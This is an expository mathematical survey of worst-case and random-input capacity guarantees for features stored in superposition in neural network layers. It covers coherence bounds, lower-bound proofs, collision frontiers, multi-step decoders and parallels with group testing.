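# Worst-Case and Random-Input Guarantees on Interference in Superposition

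## What a capacity result promises about interference

In a neural network, a layer with d neurons produces d numbers for each input and passes them to the next layer. Researchers look in these numbers for features, which are properties of the input such as being written in French, mentioning a dog or being a question. Trained networks mostly do not use the simplest arrangement, in which each feature has its own neuron. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated features, and a language model seems to need far more features than any one of its layers has neurons.

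The superposition hypothesis accounts for both facts. It holds that a layer stores each feature as a direction in d-dimensional space, and that it stores more directions than the space has dimensions. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the stored directions overlap, and an active feature then looks like a faint activation of the features whose directions overlap with its own. This effect is called interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They acknowledge that earlier work had proposed the idea, but they knew of no unambiguous demonstration, and they provided one by training small networks on synthetic data. They argue that superposition is useful when features are sparse. If few features are active on any one input, they seldom interfere, and a nonlinearity such as the ReLU,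 which replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove small amounts of interference when they do.

A capacity result is a theorem relating the width d of a layer, the number m of features it stores, and the number k that can be active together while each remains readable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that apparently conflicting bounds often assume different decoders, input distributions or permitted errors. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves two bounds for the same decoder. In one, k can grow in proportion to d, up to a logarithmic factor, and in the other only like the square root of d. The bounds differ because the theorems cover different inputs.

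### Features, codes and readouts

Most of the theory uses an on/off model. Each of the m features is either present in the input (xᵢ = 1) or absent (xᵢ = 0), and the set S of features that are present, the active set, has at most k members. The layer assigns to feature i a direction wᵢ of length 1, and the collection of all m directions is the code. The state of the layer is the sum of the active directions:

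h = Σ wⱼ, over all j in S.

Features in real networks also come in degrees, but the on/off case already contains the difficulty.

To find out whether feature i is on, take the inner product of h with wᵢ. A direction of length 1 has inner product 1 with itself, so

x̂ᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, over all j in S other than i.

The first term is the correct value and the sum is the interference. If we call feature i present when x̂ᵢ exceeds 1/2, the result is correct whenever the interference lies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2. Positive interference can make an absent feature look present, and negative interference can hide a present one. The sum includes contributions from all k active features if feature i is absent, and from the other k − 1 if it is present.

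This one-step readout matters because a single neuron in the next layer can perform it, with wᵢ as its incoming weights, a bias of −1/2 and a ReLU. Slower decoders do better. Compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, searches among all the inputs that could have produced h for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With that decoder, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for every sparse input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) compare their own results with this classical one in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They also allow a feature's readout direction to differ from the direction that stores it, whereas here the two are the same.

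### How interfering terms add up

Let μ be the coherence of the code, the largest absolute inner product between two different directions in it. No interfering term is larger than μ, so k of them sum to at most kμ. The sum comes close to kμ only if the terms are all near the maximum and have the same sign. Garg and colleagues use this bound for their positive result. If μ is smaller than the permitted error divided by k, no sparse input can produce more interference than the permitted error.

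If the signs are random, the products of different terms in the squared sum are as often positive as negative, so they cancel on average and only the squares of the individual terms remain. The typical size of the sum is therefore √k times the typical size of one term. This is smaller than the worst-case bound because it uses √k in place of k and the typical inner product in place of the largest. Elhage and colleagues mention the second difference in an aside, where they contrast the sum of squared inner products, which governs average error in a linear model, with the coherence that compressed sensing uses.

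The smallest possible case, which Shi and colleagues work through, has two features and one neuron. The first feature is stored as +1 and the second as −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The reading for the first feature is ReLU(h), and the reading for the second is ReLU(−h). Both readings are right if at most one feature is on. If both are on, they cancel, h is 0, and both readings are wrong. A guarantee for every input with at most k active features therefore holds only up to k = 1. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the failure happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs when p = 1%. If the two features always occurred together, the same code would misread every input that contained either one.

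### Three orders of quantifiers

We can think of a designer choosing the code and an opponent, or chance, choosing the active set. A theorem's guarantee depends on which is chosen first and which may be chosen at random.

- An every-input guarantee: there is a code such that, for every active set of at most k features, the readout is correct.
- A random-input guarantee: there is a code such that, if chance draws the active set from a stated distribution, the readout is correct with high probability.
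- A fixed-set guarantee: for every active set of at most k features, if the designer then draws the code at random, the readout is correct with high probability.

An every-input guarantee holds even if an opponent studies the code before choosing the input. The theorem of Garg and colleagues and the "worst-case support model" of Ivanitskiy and colleagues are both of this kind.

A random-input guarantee assumes that the active set is drawn at random instead of chosen by an opponent, and it tolerates some bad active sets as long as they are rare. Compressed sensing has long had such theorems for its own decoders. Arguments from coherence alone guarantee recovery only up to about √d active features, a limit known in that field as the square-root bottleneck. *Probabilistic Recovery Guarantees for Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2012) describes one way past this limit, which is to fix the code and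 randomize only the sparse vector. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes a theorem of that type: if the coherence and the spectral norm of the code (the most by which it can stretch a vector) are both small, then most k-sparse signals can be recovered. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove the counterpart for the one-step readout, assuming that each feature is active independently with the same probability.

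A fixed-set guarantee assumes that an adversary chooses which k of the m features are active before the feature directions are drawn. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a width of order k log m suffices for such a guarantee with the one-step readout, whereas the known guarantee for every input needs order k² log m.

### An example: 4,096 neurons and a million features

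Suppose d = 4096 and m = 1,000,000, and the designer draws each direction independently and uniformly at random. The inner product of two such directions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d = 1/64, or about 0.016.

Everything else follows from one tail bound, whose proof is short. Fix wᵢ and let U be its inner product with one random direction. The odd moments of U vanish by symmetry, and Vompa shows by a counting argument that its even moments are no larger than those of a Gaussian variable with variance 1/d. Expanding the exponential as a power series then gives, for any λ,

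average of exp(λU) ≤ exp(λ²/2d).

The interference I from k active features is a sum of k independent copies of U, so the average of exp(λI) is at most exp(kλ²/2d). Markov's inequality says that a positive quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Applied to exp(λI), it bounds the chance that I reaches t by exp(−λt + kλ²/2d). The best choice is λ = dt/k. Doubling the result to cover negative interference gives

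probability that |I| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2k).

Start with the every-input guarantee. With k = 1 the bound concerns a single pair of directions: their inner product reaches μ in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that reach μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2), the same expression that Garg and colleagues obtain for codes with random ±1/√d entries. It falls to 1 at

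μ = 2√(ln m / d) = 2√(13.82 / 4096) ≈ 0.116.

That is roughly the coherence to expect, about seven times the typical inner product. Interference stays under 1/2 on every input if kμ < 1/2, which means k < 4.3. So the guarantee covers 4 active features. (The value 0.116 marks the level where the expected count drops to one, so a particular draw may land slightly above it. With the exact tail of the distribution in place of the bound, the coherence stays below 0.12 in more than 99% of draws, and 4 × 0.12 is still under 1/2.)

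For the fixed-set guarantee, put t = 1/2. One readout then fails with probability at most 2 exp(−d/8k). There are m readouts, one for each feature, and the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum, 2m exp(−d/8k). Allow a total of 1%:

2,000,000 × exp(−512/k) ≤ 0.01, so 512/k ≥ ln(200,000,000) ≈ 19.1, so k ≤ 26.8.

That allows 26 active features, with all million features read correctly at least 99 times in 100. The interference is then typically √26/64, or about 0.08, and the threshold is more than six times that. By the coherence estimate, interference from the same 26 features could be as large as 3.

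The estimate of 26 is conservative. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a Gaussian approximation to the tail came close to the observed failure rates where failures were rare. Using that approximation here would raise the estimate to 31. The gap between the two guarantees also grows with the layer's width. In a layer four times as wide, with the same million features, the coherence argument covers 8 active features and the tail bound covers 107.

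The figure of 26 also holds for random inputs. Suppose the active set is drawn at random from any distribution over sets of at most 26 features, and the designer draws the code without regard to that distribution. The readout then fails in at most 1% of cases, counted over both draws, so at most one code in ten can fail on more than one input in ten. Most random codes therefore have a random-input guarantee, whether the distribution spreads evenly over all active sets or favours a few of them. This guarantee requires the code and the distribution to be chosen independently of each other.

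### Why a fixed-set guarantee is easy to misread

The words "for every active set" come after "with high probability" in the every-input guarantee and before it in the fixed-set guarantee, a difference that ordinary prose blurs. In *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices*, Ayaz and Rauhut (2010) call these uniform and nonuniform recovery, respectively. In the nonuniform case, a small exceptional set of random matrices (here, codes) fails, and which matrices belong to it may depend on the signal, so any particular code may fail for some signal.

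In the example, there are about 10¹²⁹ ways to choose 26 active features from a million. The probability of failure on each set is bounded at about half a percent, so a typical code could still fail on some 10¹²⁷ of them. Extending the fixed-set guarantee to every input by the same method means adding up the failure probabilities over all the active sets as well as over the m readouts. This sum stays below 1% for k = 5 but exceeds it for k = 6. The method therefore allows five active features, one more than the coherence argument and 21 fewer than the fixed-set guarantee.

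A cleverer proof won't close the gap for this code either. For almost any feature, the eight largest inner products with the other 999,999 directions are around 0.07 each and add up to about 0.56. If only those eight features are active, the original feature is wrongly read as present. An opponent who can see the code therefore needs 8 features to cause an error, while a random draw of 26 almost never causes one.

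The low figure comes from the worst pairs in a random code, not from the layer's width alone. By the Welch–Rankin bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues quote, every code of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.0156. A code that attained this bound would tolerate 32 active features on every input.

The confusion also has a historical reason. For the decoders of classical compressed sensing, the order of the quantifiers hardly affects the required width, so mixing up the two guarantees makes little difference. Ayaz and Rauhut compare a width of order k log(m/k) for uniform recovery with about 2k log m for nonuniform recovery. With a one-step readout, the two widths differ by roughly a factor of k.

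Whether the distinction matters in practice depends on how often the code changes. *Quantizing Heavy-tailed Data in Statistical Estimation* (2022) notes that a nonuniform guarantee requires a new random matrix for each signal, whereas applications typically use one fixed matrix for all signals. *Sublinear Time, Measurement-Optimal, Sparse Recovery For All* (2010), which calls uniform guarantees "forall" and nonuniform ones "foreach", adds the case of an adversary who watches how a system reacts to one signal, learns something about the matrix, and constructs the next signal to defeat it. Both concerns apply to a trained network, because its weights stay the same across inputs and anyone who can query it can learn about them.

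### What the gap leaves open

Vompa describes the fixed-set setting as the one in which networks typically operate. The theorem does not establish this, and the paper's discussion of limitations calls the link to language models speculative. The proof needs directions that are independent of the active set. There is reason to doubt that trained networks meet this condition, because training adjusts the directions on the same inputs whose features they will carry. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can come to occupy similar directions. Their overlap is far larger than a random code would produce. On most texts it helps, since each feature is evidence for the other, but on a text about Christmas in July it pushes the network towards a wrong answer.

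Natural inputs might resemble independent random draws, in which case the relevant figure is about 26 and sharp thresholds can refine it. They might resemble the opponent's choices, with active features whose interference tends to have the same sign, and then the figure is nearer 4. Or they might resemble neither. Real inputs may use only a limited list of active sets, so that a proof has far fewer than 10¹²⁹ cases to cover, and training may have fitted the network's code to the most common combinations at the expense of rare ones. The answer depends partly on which features occur together in language and images, and partly on what training does with the overlaps.

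## Proofs that hold for every sparse input

The coherence argument shows how many active features, k, a given width d allows. Solving the same inequalities for d shows how the width must grow with k.

Let ε be the error we permit in each readout. If the coherence is below ε/k, then k interfering terms sum to less than ε on every input. This also holds for features that take values between −1 and 1, since none contributes more than it would when fully on. For a random code, setting μ = ε/k in the earlier estimate m² exp(−dμ²/2) and requiring the result to be at most δ gives

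d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

A width of order k² log m is therefore enough, which is the upper bound that Garg and colleagues prove. The number of features can grow exponentially with d/k², so even under the strictest guarantee, a layer can represent many more features than it has neurons. But the required width grows with k². With a million features, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 4,100 neurons when k = 4 and about 174,000 when k = 26. The fixed-set guarantee needed only 4,096 neurons for 26 active features.

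### Why no code does much better

Garg and colleagues show that no code can reduce d by more than a logarithmic factor compared with random directions. If each readout has an error below ε on every input with at most k active features, then d is at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), with a constant that depends on ε. The theorem assumes that m is larger than 5k³/ε². Some condition of this sort is necessary, because a layer with one neuron per feature has d = m and no interference.

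A network may read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. If wⱼ is the direction that stores feature j and vᵢ is the direction that reads feature i, then feature j disturbs readout i by ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩. An overlap between two storage directions therefore does no harm by itself, and showing that many directions in a small space must overlap does not prove the bound.

Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case from a code of nearly orthogonal directions c₁, …, cₘ with two spare members p and q. They store feature i along cᵢ + λp and read it along cᵢ + λq. With λ = 3, any two storage directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readout directions, but a feature's own storage and readout directions have a cosine of only about 0.1. The interference is still small because ⟨cᵢ + λq, cⱼ + λp⟩ expands into inner products of nearly orthogonal vectors. They estimate that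 the construction multiplies the required width by (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 here. The mismatch between a feature's two directions also depends on long vectors, because if all the wⱼ and vᵢ have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, the two directions must nearly coincide.

The lower-bound proof works with the m × m matrix M whose (i, j) entry is ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩. This matrix has rank at most d because the vectors are d-dimensional. Its diagonal entries are within ε of 1 because the readout must be right when a single feature is on.

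Suppose some row i had 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them would share a sign. If k features with same-sign entries were active and feature i were off, the interference in readout i would exceed ε. A code that satisfies the guarantee therefore has no such row, and the rest of the proof must show that a low-rank matrix has one.

**Alon's rank bound.** Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix close to the identity cannot have low rank. If an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η in absolute value, with η between 1/√n and 1/2, its rank is at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)).

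The proof starts from the standard inequality that the square of a matrix's trace is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries. Here the trace is n and the squared entries sum to at most n + n²η², so the rank is at least n/(1 + nη²). For large n that is roughly 1/η², without the logarithm of n. The proof gains the logarithm by raising every entry to the power t, which leaves the ones unchanged and shrinks the other entries to at most ηᵗ in absolute value. The rank can grow to at most the number of degree-t products of d coordinates, which is the binomial coefficient C(d + t − 1, t), because ⟨v, w⟩ᵗ is itself an inner product between vectors of such products. If t is just large enough that ηᵗ ≤ 1/√n, the off-diagonal squares sum to at most n, so the new matrix has rank at least n²/(2n) = n/2. Hence C(d + t − 1, t) ≥ n/2, and solving for d gives Alon's bound.

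**From one bad pair to many.** Dividing each row of M by its diagonal entry puts ones on the diagonal without changing the rank. Applying Alon's bound to the whole scaled matrix would give only one entry above ε/k, but the argument needs 2k in one row. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the bound to every square block formed by the rows and columns of r = m/(4k + 1) features. If d is below a certain multiple of (k²/log k) log r, each block contains an entry above ε/k, so any r features include two that interfere by more than ε/k in at least one direction.

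**Turán's theorem.** The proof uses a graph with one point for each feature and a link between any two features that interfere this strongly. Any r points include a linked pair. By Turán's theorem, such a graph has the fewest links when the points are divided into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and all the points within each group are linked. The graph therefore has at least m²/2r − m/2 links, which equals 2km for this choice of r. Each link stands for at least one large entry of M, and M has m rows, so some row holds at least 2k large entries, which is forbidden.

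*On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) also uses the graph argument to count the large entries of such matrices. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about log k.

### Why a bias and a threshold do not escape it

A neuron adds a bias and applies a ReLU, and the next layer often needs only a feature's on/off state, not its exact value. Both facts help in small cases. In the example of two features on one neuron, with h = x₁ − x₂, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear estimate of either feature explains half its variance, however rarely the features are on, whereas the ReLU readings are wrong only when both are on.

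Thresholding the readouts does not remove the quadratic growth. Suppose readout i reports its feature as present exactly when ⟨vᵢ, h⟩ exceeds a threshold tᵢ, which may differ between features. Scale vᵢ so that ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩ = 1. The empty input gives a reading of 0 and must not trigger a report, so tᵢ is at least 0. The input with only feature i gives a reading of 1 and must trigger a report, so tᵢ is below 1. Both bounds hold at any layer width.

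The same graph argument, with 1/(k − 1) in place of ε/k, shows that if the width is too small, some row of M has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than 1/(k − 1) in absolute value.

- If k of them are positive, activating those k features without feature i gives a reading above 1, and the readout reports a feature that is absent.
- If k of them are negative, activating k − 1 of them together with feature i gives a reading below 0, and the readout misses a feature that is present.

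Garg and colleagues write out the proof for the positive case, and the negative case differs only in the constant. Their result holds for k < √m and extends to every increasing activation function. Such a function never reverses the order of two readings, so if the readings can be told apart after the function is applied, a threshold could have told them apart before. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer decoder could achieve.

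### An exact test for a given code

The theorem concerns all codes at once and gives only an order of growth. For a particular code that reads each feature along its storage direction, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact criterion that is easy to compute. For each feature i, let Pᵢ be the sum of its k largest positive inner products with other features, and let Nᵢ be the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative ones. If a row runs out of entries of one sign, the missing terms count as zero. With directions of length 1, suitable biases exist for every input with at most k active features if and only if

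Pᵢ + Nᵢ < 1 for every feature i.

When feature i is off, the active features can raise its reading to at most Pᵢ. When it is on, the other k − 1 active features can lower its reading to as little as 1 − Nᵢ. A threshold can separate the two cases exactly when Pᵢ < 1 − Nᵢ. One can check this condition by computing the inner products and sorting them for each feature, whereas the corresponding criterion for compressed sensing, the null space property, is hard to verify for a given matrix.

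The test sharpens the figures for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A code fails at k = 6 only if some feature has 11 others, six raising its reading and five lowering it, whose inner products with it have absolute values that sum to at least 1. There are about 10⁶⁷ ways to choose these 12 features and their roles. The tail bound gives each choice a probability of at most exp(−4096/22), or about 10⁻⁸¹, so almost every random code passes. At k = 8 a random code fails whatever the bias, because a typical feature's eight largest positive inner products sum to about 0.56 and its seven most negative to about −0.50, so their absolute values total more than 1. The exact limit is therefore 6 or 7, while coherence alone guarantees only 4.

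Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give a cruder quantity that is easier to analyse. A matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Let k′ be the largest k for which the inner products among any k features form a diagonally dominant matrix. For directions of length 1, this means that the k − 1 largest absolute inner products between any feature and the others sum to less than 1. The exact limit lies between ⌊k′/2⌋ and k′.

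Both halves follow from counting terms. The exact test at level k adds at most 2k − 1 inner products, so it passes whenever 2k ≤ k′. Conversely, the k − 1 largest absolute inner products sum to at most Pᵢ + Nᵢ, so a code that passes the exact test at k also has k′ ≥ k. The factor of two depends on where the bias can set the threshold. If no inner product is positive, interference can only lower a reading, so the threshold can be 0 and the exact limit equals k′. If a feature has many large inner products of both signs, the threshold must leave room for interference in both directions, which halves the limit.

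For codes with independent Gaussian entries and m ≥ d ≥ 100, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%, k′ lies between ½√(d/ln(40m²)) and (3/2)√(5d), up to rounding. Typical overlaps are enough to give the upper limit, because half of the other directions have an inner product with a given one of more than about 0.67/√d in size, and a constant multiple of √d of these add up to 1. At the sizes of the running example, the two limits are 5 and 215. They show that k′ grows no faster than √d, but they give little information about a particular layer.

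The limit can be calculated exactly for equiangular tight frames, the codes that attain the Welch–Rankin bound. Every pair of directions has the same inner product μ in absolute value, which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. So k′ is 1/μ rounded up. If m exceeds d + 1, the exact limit is half of k′, rounded down, because at least one feature always has enough overlaps of both signs. For instance, 50 such directions in 25 dimensions have μ = 1/7, so k′ = 7 and the exact limit is 3. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this code with an input that has six active features, where a single common threshold reads all 50 features correctly. The guarantee stops at 3 because some inputs with four active features fail, though most may well be read correctly.

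The factor of log k is unsettled in general, but these frames show that the division by log k in the lower bound of Garg and colleagues cannot be removed when m is only a power of k. A real equiangular tight frame has at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, and here d is of order k², so m is at most a fixed power of k. Then log(m/k) and log k are of the same order, and the lower bound reduces to order k², which the frames attain.

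### An opponent who studies the code

For Gaussian codes, the results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues place the limit between √(d/log m) and √d. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that the limit is of order √(d/log m) by writing down an input that causes an error.

Their readouts detect pairs of features. To test whether features 1 and 2 are both on, the readout takes the inner product of h with w₁ + w₂ and compares it with 3/2. Without interference, the result would be 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are on. The opponent switches on feature 1, leaves feature 2 off, and switches on the k − 1 other features whose directions align best with w₁ + w₂. The correct result is 1, so interference must add at least 1/2 to cause an error.

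Once w₁ and w₂ are fixed, the alignments of the other m − 2 directions are independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of about √2/√d. Among so many, at least k − 1 almost surely come close to √(2 ln(m/k)) standard deviations. The opponent can use them all at once, and they all push the reading upwards. The interference is then about

(k − 1) × √2 × √(2 ln(m/k)/d),

which grows in proportion to k instead of √k. It exceeds 1/2 unless d is at least of order k² log m. Li and colleagues prove this for the case where log k is small compared with log m, and they also prove that a larger multiple of k² log m protects every pair on every input.

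The same choice of features, the k best-aligned, also causes an error in an ordinary readout of one feature with its threshold at 1/2 if d is below about 8k² ln m. The coherence bound guarantees correctness once d exceeds about 16k² ln m, so for random codes the width that the every-input guarantee requires is known to within a factor of two. Given the code, an opponent can find the input that causes the error by sorting one list of inner products.

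### The collision frontier

The exact test assumes that the readout uses the storage direction. A code that fails the test might still be readable along better directions, as the construction with p and q shows. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) removes this assumption. For one feature of a given code, they ask how many features can be active before no affine rule, meaning any weighted sum of the neurons with a threshold, can detect that feature on all inputs.

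Across all inputs with at most k active features, an affine rule for feature i is a flat boundary that separates the states h where the feature is on from those where it is off. Such a boundary exists exactly when the convex hulls of the two sets, meaning all weighted averages of their points, do not touch. Borobia and colleagues show that averaging amounts to letting features be partly on, with values between 0 and 1 that sum to at most k. The hulls touch if some such mixture without feature i produces the same state as feature i together with another mixture.

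To find the smallest k at which this happens, write the direction of feature i as a combination of the others, wᵢ = Σ zⱼwⱼ, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. The positive coefficients describe the mixture without feature i, and the negative ones describe the mixture that accompanies it. The first mixture uses Σ zⱼ⁺ of the permitted activity, where zⱼ⁺ is the positive part of zⱼ. The second uses 1 + Σ zⱼ⁻, where zⱼ⁻ is the size of the negative part and the 1 is feature i itself. The collision frontier of feature i is

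κᵢ = the minimum, over all such combinations, of the larger of Σ zⱼ⁺ and 1 + Σ zⱼ⁻.

Some affine rule detects feature i on every input with at most k active features if and only if κᵢ > k. A frontier of 7.4 means detection is possible with up to seven active features but not with eight. If no combination exists, the frontier is infinite. Two directions in a plane that are neither parallel nor at right angles illustrate the difference from the exact test. Their overlap may be large, but neither is a multiple of the other, so suitable readout directions recover both features perfectly.

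In the example with two features on one neuron, the only combination is w₁ = −w₂, so the frontier is 2 and detection works for one active feature. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, satisfy w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, which gives a frontier of 3 and allows two active features. When all three features are active, the directions cancel and h = 0, as for the empty input. Shi and colleagues observe that no decoder can therefore tell these two inputs apart.

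Collisions between averages are a weaker obstacle than collisions between actual inputs, because two different mixtures of inputs can have the same average state even when no two inputs share a state. Such a collision yields a list of at most d + 2 states, some with the feature and some without, that no affine rule can label correctly. Anyone can check the list against the code without trusting the software that found it. Computing the frontier takes one linear programme per feature, which is feasible for small networks, and the experiments on them measure the frontier directly.

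Borobia and colleagues also prove a limit that follows from dimension alone. When m exceeds d + 1, no code of width d allows affine detection of every feature if more than ⌈d/2⌉ features are active. For large m this is far weaker than the bound of Garg and colleagues, but it holds even when m is barely larger than d.

The frontier depends very little on the distribution of inputs. If active features take values between α and 1, only the smallest value, α, matters, however rarely it occurs. As α approaches 0, a barely active feature becomes indistinguishable from an absent one, and detection fails for every code. Borobia and colleagues therefore describe the frontier as a worst case that no reweighting of inputs can change.

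### Decoders that take more than one step

The width need not grow quadratically with k if the decoder can consider all the features together. ℓ₁ minimisation, a method from compressed sensing, chooses the input with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the same encoding. With a single fixed code whose width is of order k log(m/k), it recovers every k-sparse input exactly.

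The proof uses the restricted isometry property, which means that the code roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two different k-sparse inputs had the same state h, their difference would be such a vector, and the code would map it to zero. The property rules this out, so h determines the input. In the version Vompa quotes, if the code changes the squared lengths of these vectors by a fraction less than √2 − 1, about 0.41, then ℓ₁ minimisation finds the input, and bounded noise in h causes only a bounded error.

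A union bound accounts for the factor of k. There are at most (em/k)ᵏ active sets of size k, so a random code works for all of them if its chance of failing on any given set is well below exp(−k ln(em/k)).

For a one-step readout, the tail bound on that chance is about exp(−d/(8k)). d/(8k) must exceed k ln(em/k), so d must be of order k² log(m/k).

For the restricted isometry property, the chance that a random code distorts lengths too much on a given set of 2k features falls like exp(−cd), once d is a sufficiently large multiple of k. The exponent is not divided by k. There are somewhat more sets to cover, but the logarithm of their number is still of order k log(m/k), so a width d of that order is enough.

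Iterative decoders illustrate the gain. A one-step readout treats every other active feature as noise. Orthogonal matching pursuit, one of the decoders Vompa describes, finds the feature that aligns best with h, removes its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. A correctly identified feature then no longer interferes with the rest. Iterative hard thresholding corrects all its estimates at each step and keeps only the k largest.

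The quadratic width is needed only when a one-step readout must succeed on every input, and relaxing either requirement removes that need. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between the quadratic and linear widths to the class of decoders, which is correct when the guarantee must cover every input. But Vompa's fixed-set theorem reaches a width of order k log m without changing the decoder.

Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding over several layers, and concludes that language models could hold features more densely than a one-step readout can recover. A standard sparse autoencoder, whose encoder takes a single step, would then miss some of them. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but gives no evidence that training finds them. Also, a neuron in the next layer could not use a feature that takes several layers to decode.

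### The same cost in group testing

Statisticians studied a closely related problem in the 1940s. Suppose that k of m blood samples carry an infection. A laboratory mixes the samples into d pools instead of testing each one, and a pool tests positive if it contains at least one infected sample. If the laboratory must fix all the pools in advance, the pools correspond to neurons, the samples to features, and the list of pools that contain a sample to that feature's direction.

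A zero-error design identifies the infected samples whichever ones they are, like an every-input guarantee. The usual way to build one is to make the pools *disjunct*, meaning that for any k samples and any other sample, some pool contains that other sample and none of the k. One can then decode each sample separately and declare it infected if all its pools test positive. Coherence gives a sufficient condition for disjunctness. If every sample is in the same number of pools, and any two samples share less than a fraction 1/k of their pools, then k infected samples can never cover all the pools of a healthy one. This shared fraction is the inner product of the two samples' membership vectors after scaling them to length 1.

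The required number of pools follows the same pattern. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, gives a lower bound of (k²/8)(log m/log k) pools for disjunct designs. *Simple Codes and Sparse Recovery with Fast Decoding* (2019) reports that random designs with order k² log(m/k) pools achieve disjunctness, so the bounds again differ by a factor of about log k. If the laboratory accepts a small probability of error, the number of pools falls to order k log m, which *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing* (2017) gives as both sufficient and necessary.

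A better decoder can help more in a neural layer than in group testing. According to *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (2026), any zero-error design with fixed pools needs at least the smaller of m and order k² log m/log k tests, however the laboratory analyses the results. If the laboratory instead chooses later pools based on earlier results, log₂ C(m, k) + k tests suffice, or about 456 for 26 infected samples among a million. A pool with two infected samples gives the same result as a pool with one, so a decoder that has found the first cannot subtract it to uncover the second. This subtraction is possible in a neural layer because its neurons add up contributions.

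## Proofs for randomly drawn inputs

In the example of 4,096 neurons and a million features, an opponent can make a given readout fail by turning on eight specific features. If each feature is on independently with probability 26 in a million, those eight are all on together less than once in 10³⁶ inputs.

The proofs use two distributions. In the independent model, each feature is active independently with the same probability p, so the expected number of active features is k = pm. If m is a million and p is 26 in a million, the actual number usually lies between 16 and 36. In the uniform model, exactly k features are active, and every set of k features is equally likely. In both models, all features are equally common, and the presence of one never makes another more likely.

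Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the independent model and keep the code fixed, so their guarantee applies to any code whose geometry meets two conditions. Li and colleagues use the uniform model and also draw the code at random. Their guarantee is less informative about any particular code, but its constants are exact.

### A proof for one fixed code

Take any code with directions of length 1 and coherence μ. For a vector u of length 1, the sum of ⟨u, wⱼ⟩² over all m features measures how strongly the whole code overlaps with u. Let s² be the largest value this sum can take. (The number s is the spectral norm of the code.) Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with suitable biases, the one-step readout identifies the entire active set with probability at least 1 − ε if

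p ≤ (1/s²) × (1/(8 ln(2m/ε)) − μ/6).

**Centring.** The interference in readout i has an average of p Σ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, summed over all j other than i. This average need not be zero, since a direction may lean towards most of the others. The bias subtracts it along with the usual 1/2:

bᵢ = −1/2 − p Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩.

The reading plus the bias is then

(xᵢ − 1/2) + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩(xⱼ − p).

The first term is 1/2 if feature i is on and −1/2 if it is off. So if the remaining sum lies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2 in every readout, the ReLU output is positive for exactly the features that are on.

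**Bounding one readout.** Each term of that sum has mean zero, is at most μ in size, and has variance p(1 − p)⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩². The features are independent, so the variances add, and their total is at most ps². Bernstein's inequality covers sums of this kind. If independent terms have mean zero, size at most μ and total variance at most V, their sum reaches t in absolute value with probability at most

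2 exp(−(t²/2)/(V + μt/3)).

With t = 1/2 and V = ps², the bound is 2 exp(−(1/8)/(ps² + μ/6)).

There are m readouts, so the chance that at least one fails is at most m times this bound. Requiring the product to be at most ε and solving for p gives the theorem.

To see how many active features this allows, consider s². Averaged over all unit vectors u, the total overlap is m/d for every code, so s² is at least m/d. Codes that reach this minimum, called tight, overlap equally with every direction in the space. Random codes come close: at the sizes of the example, their s² is about 13% above the minimum. If the code is tight and μ is much smaller than 1/ln m, the condition becomes roughly

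k ≤ d/(8 ln(2m/ε)).

The number of active features can therefore grow like d/log m. Under the every-input guarantee, the equiangular tight frames and random codes that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse allow at most on the order of √d active features. Multiplying the width d by 100 multiplies the first limit by 100 but the second by only 10.

The same proof also shows that if the network doubles each ReLU output, all the doubled outputs lie within δ of the true 0 or 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee requires a stricter limit on k, which replaces the bracket in the theorem with δ²/(8 ln(2m/ε)) − δμ/6. For a code of very low coherence, halving the permitted error therefore divides the permitted k by about four.

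Only the second step uses independence. Bernstein's inequality requires it because the average of a product of exponentials equals the product of their averages when the terms are independent. The centring step needs only the frequency of each feature, and these frequencies can differ. The last step adds up failure probabilities, which doesn't require independence. If active features came in groups, the variance of the interference would include covariances, which neither s² nor μ bounds.

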